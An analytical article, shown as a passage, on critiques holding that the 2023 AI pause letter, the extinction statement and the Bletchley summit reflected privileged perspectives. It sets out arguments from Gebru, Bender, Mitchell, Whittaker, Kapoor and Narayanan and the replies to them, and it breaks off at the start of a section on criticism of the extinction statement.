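# Privilege critiques of the 2023 AI pause letter, extinction statement and Bletchley summit

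## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction moved from specialist circles into general politics. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government hosted an international summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park.

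The privilege critique came from people who were themselves worried about AI, several of them researchers on bias in AI systems. They argued that the warnings reflected the position and interests of the well-off, powerful technologists who issued them, and overlooked people whom AI was already harming. The critique's best-known proponents had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which FLI had cited in support of its letter.

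### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

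The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, which it took as a fair proxy for a system's power. Products already on the market could stay there, and FLI did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research, though these requests got less notice. Its opening questions raise propaganda and lost jobs first, then nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

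FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. The institute's founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk signed the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, though Tegmark told the agency that Musk had no role in the drafting.

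The letter is dated about a week before most people could read it. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too soon. The philosophy blog Daily Nous noted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* that the letter had over 1,100 signatures by the night of Tuesday 28 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed.

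Some early signatures on the pause letter were fake. Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates had appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. FLI told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that it had tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until it had caught up on vetting.

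Any single figure for the letter's support is misleading without a date. Reuters counted more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) FAQ bearing the same date mentions over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which together exceed Reuters' total, but FLI kept updating that page, so its numbers may be later. By September, FLI was claiming more than 30,000 signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and in August 2026 the counter on the letter stood at 31,810. Figures above 50,000 also circulated in 2023, but they are hard to reconcile with FLI's own count unless they include unverified names.

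The labs did not stop. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described the request as "largely ignored".

### The extinction statement and the summit

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took a different approach, publishing a signed one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long. In that preamble, published on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show how many of them shared that concern.

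On the day of release, Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the statement. The list was much shorter than FLI's but much more reliable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified each person by email or personal contact. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Altman, whose signature on the FLI letter had been fake. No leader from Meta signed.

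Unlike the pause letter, the statement proposes no policy, so a signatory could favour a moratorium, a licensing scheme or only further research. The statement also does not mention discrimination or misinformation. In the accompanying press release, which most readers of the statement did not see, the center said it was crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people around the world already felt, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

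Rishi Sunak's government organised the summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire. It was about "frontier AI", a term for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's web page *AI Safety Summit* (2023) promised a meeting of governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The government added the list of confirmed attendees to the page on 31 October, and the choice of guests was itself disputed.

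### Two research communities

The dispute involves two loose groups of researchers. AI safety researchers focus on catastrophic risk, especially existential risk, which is the chance that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. FLI's letter cites several of their standard works, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. AI ethics researchers focus on present harms, meaning harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. One typical study from this group, co-authored by Timnit Gebru, found that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour.

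The two groups' concerns overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI also cited, had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. In the FAQ, FLI listed discrimination, adverse effects on labour and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. The labels therefore describe where a group puts most of its effort, but are a poor guide to what any one member believes.

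Critics often connect AI safety with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. One argument for it is that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, so even a small cut in the probability of extinction could be worth more than a large benefit to the living. Someone working on biased courtroom software would understandably find this alarming. But fear of extinction does not require longtermism. An extinction event in the next few decades would kill everyone now alive, which is reason enough to worry for a person who thinks it likely, even if they give no weight to future generations.

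### "Stochastic Parrots" and the dispute at Google

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models, which learn from text to predict text, could be too big. One estimate they cite put the emissions from a single training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also worried about the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents young people, rich countries and the dominant opinions within those countries, and companies were gathering more of it than anyone could document. They thought the race to build larger models drew researchers away from work on language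 understanding and on smaller, carefully chosen datasets.

Their title comes from a further argument, that fluent output misleads people. They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probability but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They were describing GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and whether the phrase fits later systems is disputed. Their argument about who is harmed, which already contains much of the 2023 critique, does not depend on that dispute. They argued that most language technology serves "those who already have the most privilege in society", while the harms fall on people at the margins.

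Gebru was then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and Google used large language models in its search engine. Both sides agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about what came next. Gebru announced on 2 December 2020 that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had threatened to resign unless the company met certain conditions, and that it had declined to meet them. Dean also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including recent work on making models more efficient. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft, which had 128 references and did mention some efforts to cut the models' size and cost (*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

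In February 2021 Google fired the team's other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. It accused her of moving electronic files outside the company, according to Reuters (*Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, 2021). A source told Axios that she had been searching company email for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell was also an author of the paper, under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) later credited her by her real name, along with three other collaborators who are not named in the published version.

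FLI cited the paper in the first sentence of the pause letter. It comes first in an alphabetical list of twelve works that the institute offered as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. This was an odd use of the paper, because Bender and colleagues had denied that language models understood anything and had traced the dangers to the companies that build them and the people who believe or misuse their output. The authors objected within days.

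### The four claims

The charge was nearly seven years old by then, if not older. Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, made it in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a New York Times essay from June 2016. Crawford called the hand-wringing over superintelligent machines a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into algorithms. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", but that for people who already faced bias "the threats are here", in a passage reprinted by the blog Boing Boing. That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo made a similar case in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in the journal Nature. Their examples included predictive policing and unexplained loan refusals.

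Crawford's few sentences make several claims at once, as do most later versions of the critique. This section separates them into four, since someone can accept one and reject the rest. None of the four claims is that the warnings are false.

"Affluent white men" is a claim about who speaks, which can be checked by counting the documents' signatories, the summit's guests and the people journalists quote. The famous names are not a reliable sample. The extinction statement's signatories include a US congressman, a former president of Estonia, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and professors at Chinese universities. They are not all technologists, though most of them have some power.

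Testing the claim about who is already exposed to harm requires case records, audits of working systems and figures on which groups suffer most. Bender and colleagues give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Few people in the debate deny that such harms occur, and FLI and the Center for AI Safety both acknowledged present harms in 2023. The open questions are how unevenly the harms fall and whether the people warning about extinction are themselves safe from them.

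Another critique concerns who gains from the warning. Suppose a government, alarmed about extinction, required an expensive licence for training large models. A company that could afford the licence might welcome the rule because a start-up could not. If that company had helped to write the rule, this would be regulatory capture, in which firms shape the regulation meant to restrain them. Showing this takes evidence from lobbying, money and the content of actual rules, beyond the fact that a signatory runs an AI company. The suspected beneficiaries also differ between the two documents. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, so people accused Musk of trying to slow a competitor, whereas OpenAI's own chief executive signed the extinction statement.

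The last claim, the distraction claim, is that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms, as would happen if a regulator moved ten of its twenty investigators from biased hiring software to rogue superintelligence. This claim is the hardest to test because it is about cause and effect, so one has to estimate how much attention and money present harms would have received if nobody had published the letter or the statement. Alarm about extinction might instead increase the total by bringing new reporters and funds to the whole subject, including discrimination. In that case the distraction claim would be wrong, however privileged the signatories were.

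## What the Stochastic Parrots authors said about the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, within days of the pause letter's release, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation that Gebru founded. Bender lists it in *Media*, a list of her public writing, as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*.

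The four wrote that it was "indeed time to act" and that they supported a number of FLI's recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They gave the example of "provenance and watermarking systems", which help people tell real media from synthetic and which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures.

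The four counted phrases in the letter such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" as hype. They argued that such language exaggerates what the software can do and deceives people into thinking a sentient being is behind the output. This argument extends their 2021 point about fluent text. They criticized the letter's optimism just as strongly. FLI had offered the prospect of a "flourishing" future if things went well, and the four thought it dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of either utopia or apocalypse.

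PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* describes the harms that the Stochastic Parrots authors considered more pressing. They accused companies of exploiting workers and of "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of firms. They also warned that synthetic media was reproducing oppression and damaging the information people rely on, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Rules requiring companies to disclose their training data or pay data workers properly, for example, would apply to GPT-4 as well as its successors, whereas the proposed pause would not have affected GPT-4.

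They also disliked the letter's picture of a future in which society has to "adapt" to AI and cope with the disruption. They saw the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", and thought people could change more than its speed. This is a reasonable complaint about the demand for a pause, but it is less fair to the whole letter, since FLI had also asked for liability, audits and new regulators.

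The authors then linked FLI to longtermism, which PC Gamer describes as valuing hypothetical people in the far future over people alive today. Longtermist calculations can lead people to neglect the living, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists.

Some critics used the word "longtermist" even more loosely. The Conversation's *Let’s base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* describes the phrase "powerful digital minds" as "a longtermist interpretation of AI's development". But the claim that AI systems will become powerful minds is a forecast about technology, and someone who cares only about the present can make it.

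### The charges and the replies

Mitchell put the privilege critique most directly when she told Reuters that "ignoring active harms" was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her remark is about who is already exposed to harm. People whom a biased system has rejected for a job or a loan can't put off the problem until the superintelligence question is settled, but people who fare well under such systems can.

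Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), replied through Reuters that both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI should be taken seriously. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) gives a longer answer, citing FLI's past support for the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, for the Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading claims about AI, and for arms control for autonomous weapons. The version Fox Business quoted in 2023 acknowledged the present harms and thanked those who worked on them. The current version adds that the harms are "deeply concerning and merit work to solve".

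If Mitchell meant "ignoring" literally, these answers and the letter's opening questions about propaganda and lost jobs rebut her. They are much weaker evidence against a milder reading, that FLI knew about the present harms but still reserved its emergency measure for something else.

The statement's line about privilege was aimed at the people building AI systems, whom FLI was asking to stop. The four wrote that it was not their role to fit in with what "a few privileged individuals" chose to prioritise and build. Because the line is about who makes those decisions, it fits OpenAI's leaders better than FLI, although at least one AI company founder, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, signed the letter.

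Mitchell returned to the subject in a 2023 interview with TIME, describing an insular way of thinking in the culture that creates AI that "disproportionately excludes women and people of color". She thought that, as a result, companies were promising to align their systems with human values while knowing little about how much those values vary. FLI only partly addressed this kind of criticism in its FAQ, where it wrote that all concerned stakeholders should be able to contribute to making AI beneficial, but most of the letter's signatories had their own reasons for signing and had no part in writing it.

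Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and so advanced a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". This was widely taken to mean Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018. Tegmark found the suspicion that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious". He said that the letter was "not about one company" and that Musk had no part in drafting it.

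Reuters corrected its story to say that the Musk Foundation was "a major, not the primary donor" to FLI. PC Gamer calls the foundation FLI's largest listed donor and puts its 2021 contribution at €3,531,696 ($4,177,996 at the time). These descriptions are compatible, since the largest listed donor need not supply most of the money. Fox Business reports that Musk also donated $10 million in 2015 and served as an external adviser. Musk was therefore an important funder in at least two years, but these reports don't establish that he shaped the letter. Whether a funder's interests should count against a warning at all is a separate question.

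Mitchell also held that talk of AI ending the world perversely helps the companies promoting it, according to TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*. This seems to conflict with the accusation about Musk, because FLI wanted those companies to halt their most important projects, but both could be true if the companies ignored the request and still benefited from the publicity. They did ignore it, but neither Mitchell's remarks nor the joint statement shows how much the publicity helped them.

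The four authors made the distraction claim when they called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" and complained that hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that present harms and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges". This is true, but the critics' point was that attention is scarce, and compatible causes can still compete for it. A joint letter that FLI published with Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, on 25 October 2023 is better evidence of good faith. Its subtitle is *On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*, and FLI describes it as a call for three concrete US policies on current and future harms.

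The charge of hype doesn't fit under any of the four claims, because it is about whether the warning is true. FLI answered that no natural law or technical barrier rules out AI systems that match the best humans at almost any task. It conceded that it might be wrong, but thought the implications were profound if it was right. It also cited dangers that had already appeared. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to generate drugs could generate biochemical weapons, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Neither example requires anything like a superhuman mind, so they are better evidence for worrying about AI in general than for worrying about losing control of it.

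Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, defended the letter differently. He told Reuters it was sensible to consider "black swan events", meaning ones that seem unlikely but would be devastating. This argument works against an opponent who says an AI catastrophe is improbable, but the Stochastic Parrots authors said it was imaginary. If they were right, any time spent on it was wasted, and the distraction claim would be half proved. If the probability was, say, 5%, then some attention was warranted, and the dispute would be about how much. Much of what looks like a quarrel over privilege is therefore a disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

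### Dori-Hacohen's objection

Shiri Dori-Hacohen also objected to FLI's use of her work, but she did not think existential risk was a fantasy. FLI had cited *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor. A risk factor may not be an existential risk in itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive, but which could push the combatants to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

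Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor without ever reaching human-level intelligence:

- **Nuclear war.** If two nuclear-armed states believe they are in an AI arms race, and the rivalry turns military, a first strike becomes more likely. AI-assisted cyberattacks could make this worse by exposing one side's secrets to the other.
- **Pandemics.** Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and they tune it to hold attention, which favours content that makes people angry. Misinformation then spreads, trust in governments falls, and fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
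- **Climate change.** Misinformation also makes it harder for the public and politicians to agree on the danger, and training AI systems uses a lot of energy.
- **Permanent dictatorship.** AI surveillance could help a repressive government to hold on to power indefinitely. Ord's definition of existential risk covers this, because it includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if nobody dies.

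Some of these paths are stronger than others. Training one model emits a few hundred tonnes of carbon dioxide by the estimate given earlier, which is negligible beside world emissions, so the climate path depends mostly on misinformation. The pandemic path had some support from COVID-19, when false claims about vaccines spread widely online. But this is a position paper, and its authors set out to show that the paths exist. They did not estimate how probable each one is or account for ways AI might reduce the same risks.

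Dori-Hacohen made the same point to Reuters, saying that AI could worsen such dangers without matching human intelligence. Fox Business reports that she agreed with some of the letter's points. The paper also accepts that FLI's main fear is possible, since an arms race could tempt developers to cut corners on safety until one of them builds a system with general intelligence. Its authors agree that reducing the risk of a very unlikely catastrophe can be extremely valuable. This is close to the reasoning that Gebru and her co-authors objected to as longtermist.

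This makes her objection hard to classify under the four claims. She did complain that important risks short of extinction "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention", which is the distraction claim. But if her paper is right, reducing misinformation today also reduces existential risk, and the two causes compete less than either side supposed. She was harsher about Musk, calling it "pretty rich" for him to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had risen after he bought the company. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data, and she said this had already affected her lab's work on misinformation.

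Tegmark defended the citations to Reuters: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He said it did not mean that they endorse the letter or that FLI endorses everything they think. This is a normal standard for citation, but FLI doesn't clearly meet it. The sentence containing the citations begins, "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The Stochastic Parrots authors rejected the phrase "human-competitive intelligence" itself, so they did not endorse that sentence either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen come closer to endorsing it, since someone who thinks weak AI is dangerous will probably think the same of strong AI, but their paper is explicitly about systems without human-level intelligence.

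### Kapoor and Narayanan on the letter's substance

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their criticism, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The article hardly mentions who signed the letter. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, effects on jobs, and safety were among the main risks of AI, but argued that in each case FLI had picked a speculative version over one that was already hurting people.

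| Risk | What FLI warned of | What Kapoor and Narayanan thought more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flooding the internet with propaganda | People trusting chatbots that produce plausible errors |
| Work | The automation of all jobs | Companies using artists' work without payment, and paying content filterers under $2 an hour |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds that replace humanity | Hackers stealing data or spreading worms through AI assistants |

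They argued that the hard part of spreading misinformation had always been distributing it rather than writing it, and that language models don't solve that problem. Open models good enough to write disinformation had existed for some time, and the two had seen no prominent use of them for that purpose. As an example of careless use, they cited the technology site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A comparison with the error rate of CNET's human writers is missing.

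Kapoor and Narayanan also explained more fully than the Stochastic Parrots authors how a warning might help the companies it was meant to restrain. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. They thought FLI had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value, although success in exams designed for humans is weak evidence of usefulness at work. AI companies benefit if the public sees them as the makers of "otherworldly tools". Fear of malicious users also gives them an excuse for secrecy, which makes it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. OpenAI had cited that fear as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. This argument is more persuasive than speculation about Musk because it doesn't require anyone at FLI to have had bad motives.

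They objected to the pause itself on practical grounds. FLI had compared AI with technologies that governments had contained, such as human cloning, but language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, and many people know how to build them. A four-gigabyte model, based on one from Meta and roughly in the class of GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred that governments regulate each application under product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

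FLI's partial answer was that the pause would apply only to the "very small pool of actors" able to train something beyond GPT-4, not to small models on laptops. But training costs fall, so many others may later be able to train what only a few companies can train this year. A six-month pause might have gained some time, but it could not have contained the technology for long.

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI". On Twitter, Narayanan called the letter's long-term concerns valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms, as Techdirt reported. In the newsletter, the two also complained that science-fiction worries had "diverted resources" from pressing risks. They gave no figures to support this distraction claim.

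### The authors' positions in 2025 and 2026

The best-known Stochastic Parrots authors have kept to their position and in some respects hardened it. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, turned the complaint about hype into a general case against the industry. Bender has since summarised their argument as being that AI is a "parlor trick" in which fluent text creates the illusion of a thinking entity, and that companies use this illusion to sell unrelated products under the same name.

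That summary comes from Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also develops the 2023 statement's points about labour and accountability. Bender describes Amazon shops where workers in India handled the supposedly automatic payments, and self-driving cars that workers in Mexico operated remotely when needed. She argues that responsibility becomes harder to trace when an organisation lets software make a decision, partly because so many people had a hand in building, buying and using the system. None of this depends on how capable the software is, and even a very good system can hide the people who run it.

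Bender has also sharpened the objection to longtermism. The encyclopedia article endorses an argument by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024), who place longtermism in the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. They trace the movements' roots to twentieth-century eugenics. In Bender's summary, adherents treat present suffering as "immaterial" beside a future with enormous numbers of simulated people. Longtermism doesn't require that view, since a longtermist can count present suffering in full and still find that the future outweighs it, though the distinction may make no practical difference to the data worker who loses out.

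Gebru has recently emphasised who pays for research. In *Timnit Gebru*, a July 2026 interview in Scientific American, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said its incentives should be separated from corporations and the military. She praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds language-revitalisation tools on a small budget and runs its own computing cluster.

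Mitchell has called on developers not to build one kind of AI. She and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face wrote the 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, the subject of All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. An AI agent is a system that makes plans and acts on them. The proposal is narrower than FLI's pause but has no six-month limit, so Mitchell evidently doesn't object to asking developers to refrain from building something. In 2023 she objected to FLI's reasons and priorities.

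Bender stated her current view of extinction warnings most clearly in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast from May 2026 (Bender and Hanna, 2026). She and Hanna were responding to a panel on the existential threat of AI that US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, with Tegmark among the speakers. When another panellist, David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender replied, "I think it's never gonna happen!"

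Hanna read out scores from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. The best score had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna said such tests have little validity outside the test, and Bender said the answers might have been in the training data. Both cautions about the benchmark are fair, but they don't justify saying "never". Hanna also dismissed Krueger's remark that leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, and asked what his evidence was.

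Sanders is an awkward case for the privilege critique because he has spent his career attacking concentrated wealth. He told the panel that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The critics make the same complaint about power, but he used it as a reason to fear extinction. Bender attributed his position to the appeal of being the hero who saves humanity. Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. They also noticed that every speaker was a man. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, thought it a mistake for progressives to ally with the people warning of extinction just because both opposed the "tech right". Bender added that anyone who followed the money would see that neither side in that dispute represented "the vast majority of people on the planet".

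## What critics said about Hinton's warning and the extinction statement

Between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks shaped many of today's AI products, resigned from Google and began warning the public about AI. On 2 May 2023 he told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on systems that were getting smarter than people, as Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. He did not support the pause FLI proposed, calling a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023), but he thought the existential risk was close enough to justify a lot of money and hard work.

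### Hinton's remark and Whittaker's answer

CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton about Gebru, who had lost her job at Google while he held a senior position there. Hinton said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outsmarting people and taking over. The quotation appears in *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023), a profile of Gebru and four other researchers that Rolling Stone published that August.

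Meredith Whittaker replied within days. She had worked at Google until 2019, where she organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She says Google forced her out, and Google says she chose to leave. By 2023 she was president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it "stunning" that anyone would deny that present harms were existential, since they fell hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took Hinton's remark to mean, "Those aren't existential to me." Still speaking as she imagined him, she said that he had millions of dollars and investments in AI start-ups, and that only a superintelligence could threaten him, because men like him would then no longer be the most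 powerful entities in the world.

Those are Whittaker's words, not Hinton's. He did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, and she gave no evidence about his motives. Her complaint about his conduct is easier to check. She argued that raising concerns only works if the people who raise them are safe, so a senior scientist who stays silent while a company punishes them is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. She had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies. Mitchell was also upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's departure (Fortune (2023)).

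Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he had not interacted with Gebru at Google, and that he had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted had conflicting views of it. This is believable, since Google and Gebru still disagree about whether she resigned. But it is only a partial answer, because both sides agree that Google asked her to withdraw a paper, and Hinton could have objected to that without deciding whether she resigned.

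Whittaker also said that the people who had raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI were generally women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that the public paid attention only once it heard the same thing "from the father". This is a little unfair to the public, since Hinton was warning of something different, but it is a reasonable description of who got on the front page of the New York Times.

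### Whose existence counts

Whittaker gave a fuller version of her argument to Slate, in an interview that Belshaw excerpts in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. It can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of many people, including low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe.
2. People who warn of existential risk treat those harms as too small for the highest level of concern, which they keep for a danger to everyone.
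3. What the larger danger adds is a threat to people who are safe now, up to "the most privileged person in the entire world".
4. The warning therefore implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until it matters to that person, and waiting for that moment is a way of "sitting on our hands".

She did not accuse anyone of believing this outright. Her point was that it followed from the structure of their argument.

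The first step covers very different things, because her phrase was that people's existence is "threatened or otherwise shaped and harmed". Some of the cases in Rolling Stone are close to literal threats. An older Black woman in Los Angeles, whom researchers called Mellow, could not get housing because a scoring system gave her the wrong "vulnerability index", and homelessness shortens lives. She got a review only after cornering a city official at a public event. Other cases are grave but don't threaten anyone's existence. For example, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a false facial recognition match.

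Hinton and Whittaker therefore disagreed partly about the meaning of "existential". Hinton used it for threats to humanity's existence, while Whittaker used it for threats to an individual person's existence. Both uses are normal English, but Hinton's was becoming the standard for what deserved to be a global priority, so Whittaker had reason to dispute it.

The third step is the weakest. Extinction would add the most privileged people to the victims, but also several billion people who are not privileged at all. Anyone who fears extinction would presumably be almost as afraid of a catastrophe that killed everyone except the thousand richest people on Earth, although it would spare exactly the people whose safety is supposed to be driving the concern. And nobody would call a disease that killed only those thousand people an existential risk. The number of deaths and the loss of humanity's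 future seem to explain the ranking without any appeal to status.

Whittaker's conclusion could still hold for someone who ignored any harm short of extinction, but Hinton's full answer to Rolling Stone suggests that he didn't. He repeated that replacement by smarter machines was the more serious threat, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The magazine summarised this as more concern for "his hypothetical than the present reality", which leaves out the urgency. Whittaker's argument works better against governments. According to Rolling Stone, researchers spent years asking for regulation on behalf of marginalised groups, but governments began demanding results only when the harms could reach the broader population. If that is right, politicians waited until the danger could reach people like themselves.

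Whittaker also doubted that the larger danger was real. She told Fast Company that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large machine learning models, that fluent software puts people into "a kind of trance", and that we could still unplug the servers. But the danger probably doesn't depend on consciousness. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge who helped push for the extinction statement, told the Associated Press that AI systems don't need to be self-aware to threaten humanity. Bengio responded to the argument about unplugging in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, where he wrote that software is easy to copy and that people who depended on a system might resist switching it off.

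In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) offers a way to connect the two senses of "existential". She contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very advanced system with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact until society crosses a threshold it can't come back from. On that account, some of the harms Whittaker listed could be early parts of an existential catastrophe in Hinton's sense. That doesn't mean every biased system is part of one, and a wrongful arrest is worth preventing even if it adds nothing to the risk of extinction.

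### Criticism of the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May, and critics answered the same day. Most of them combined several of the four claims.

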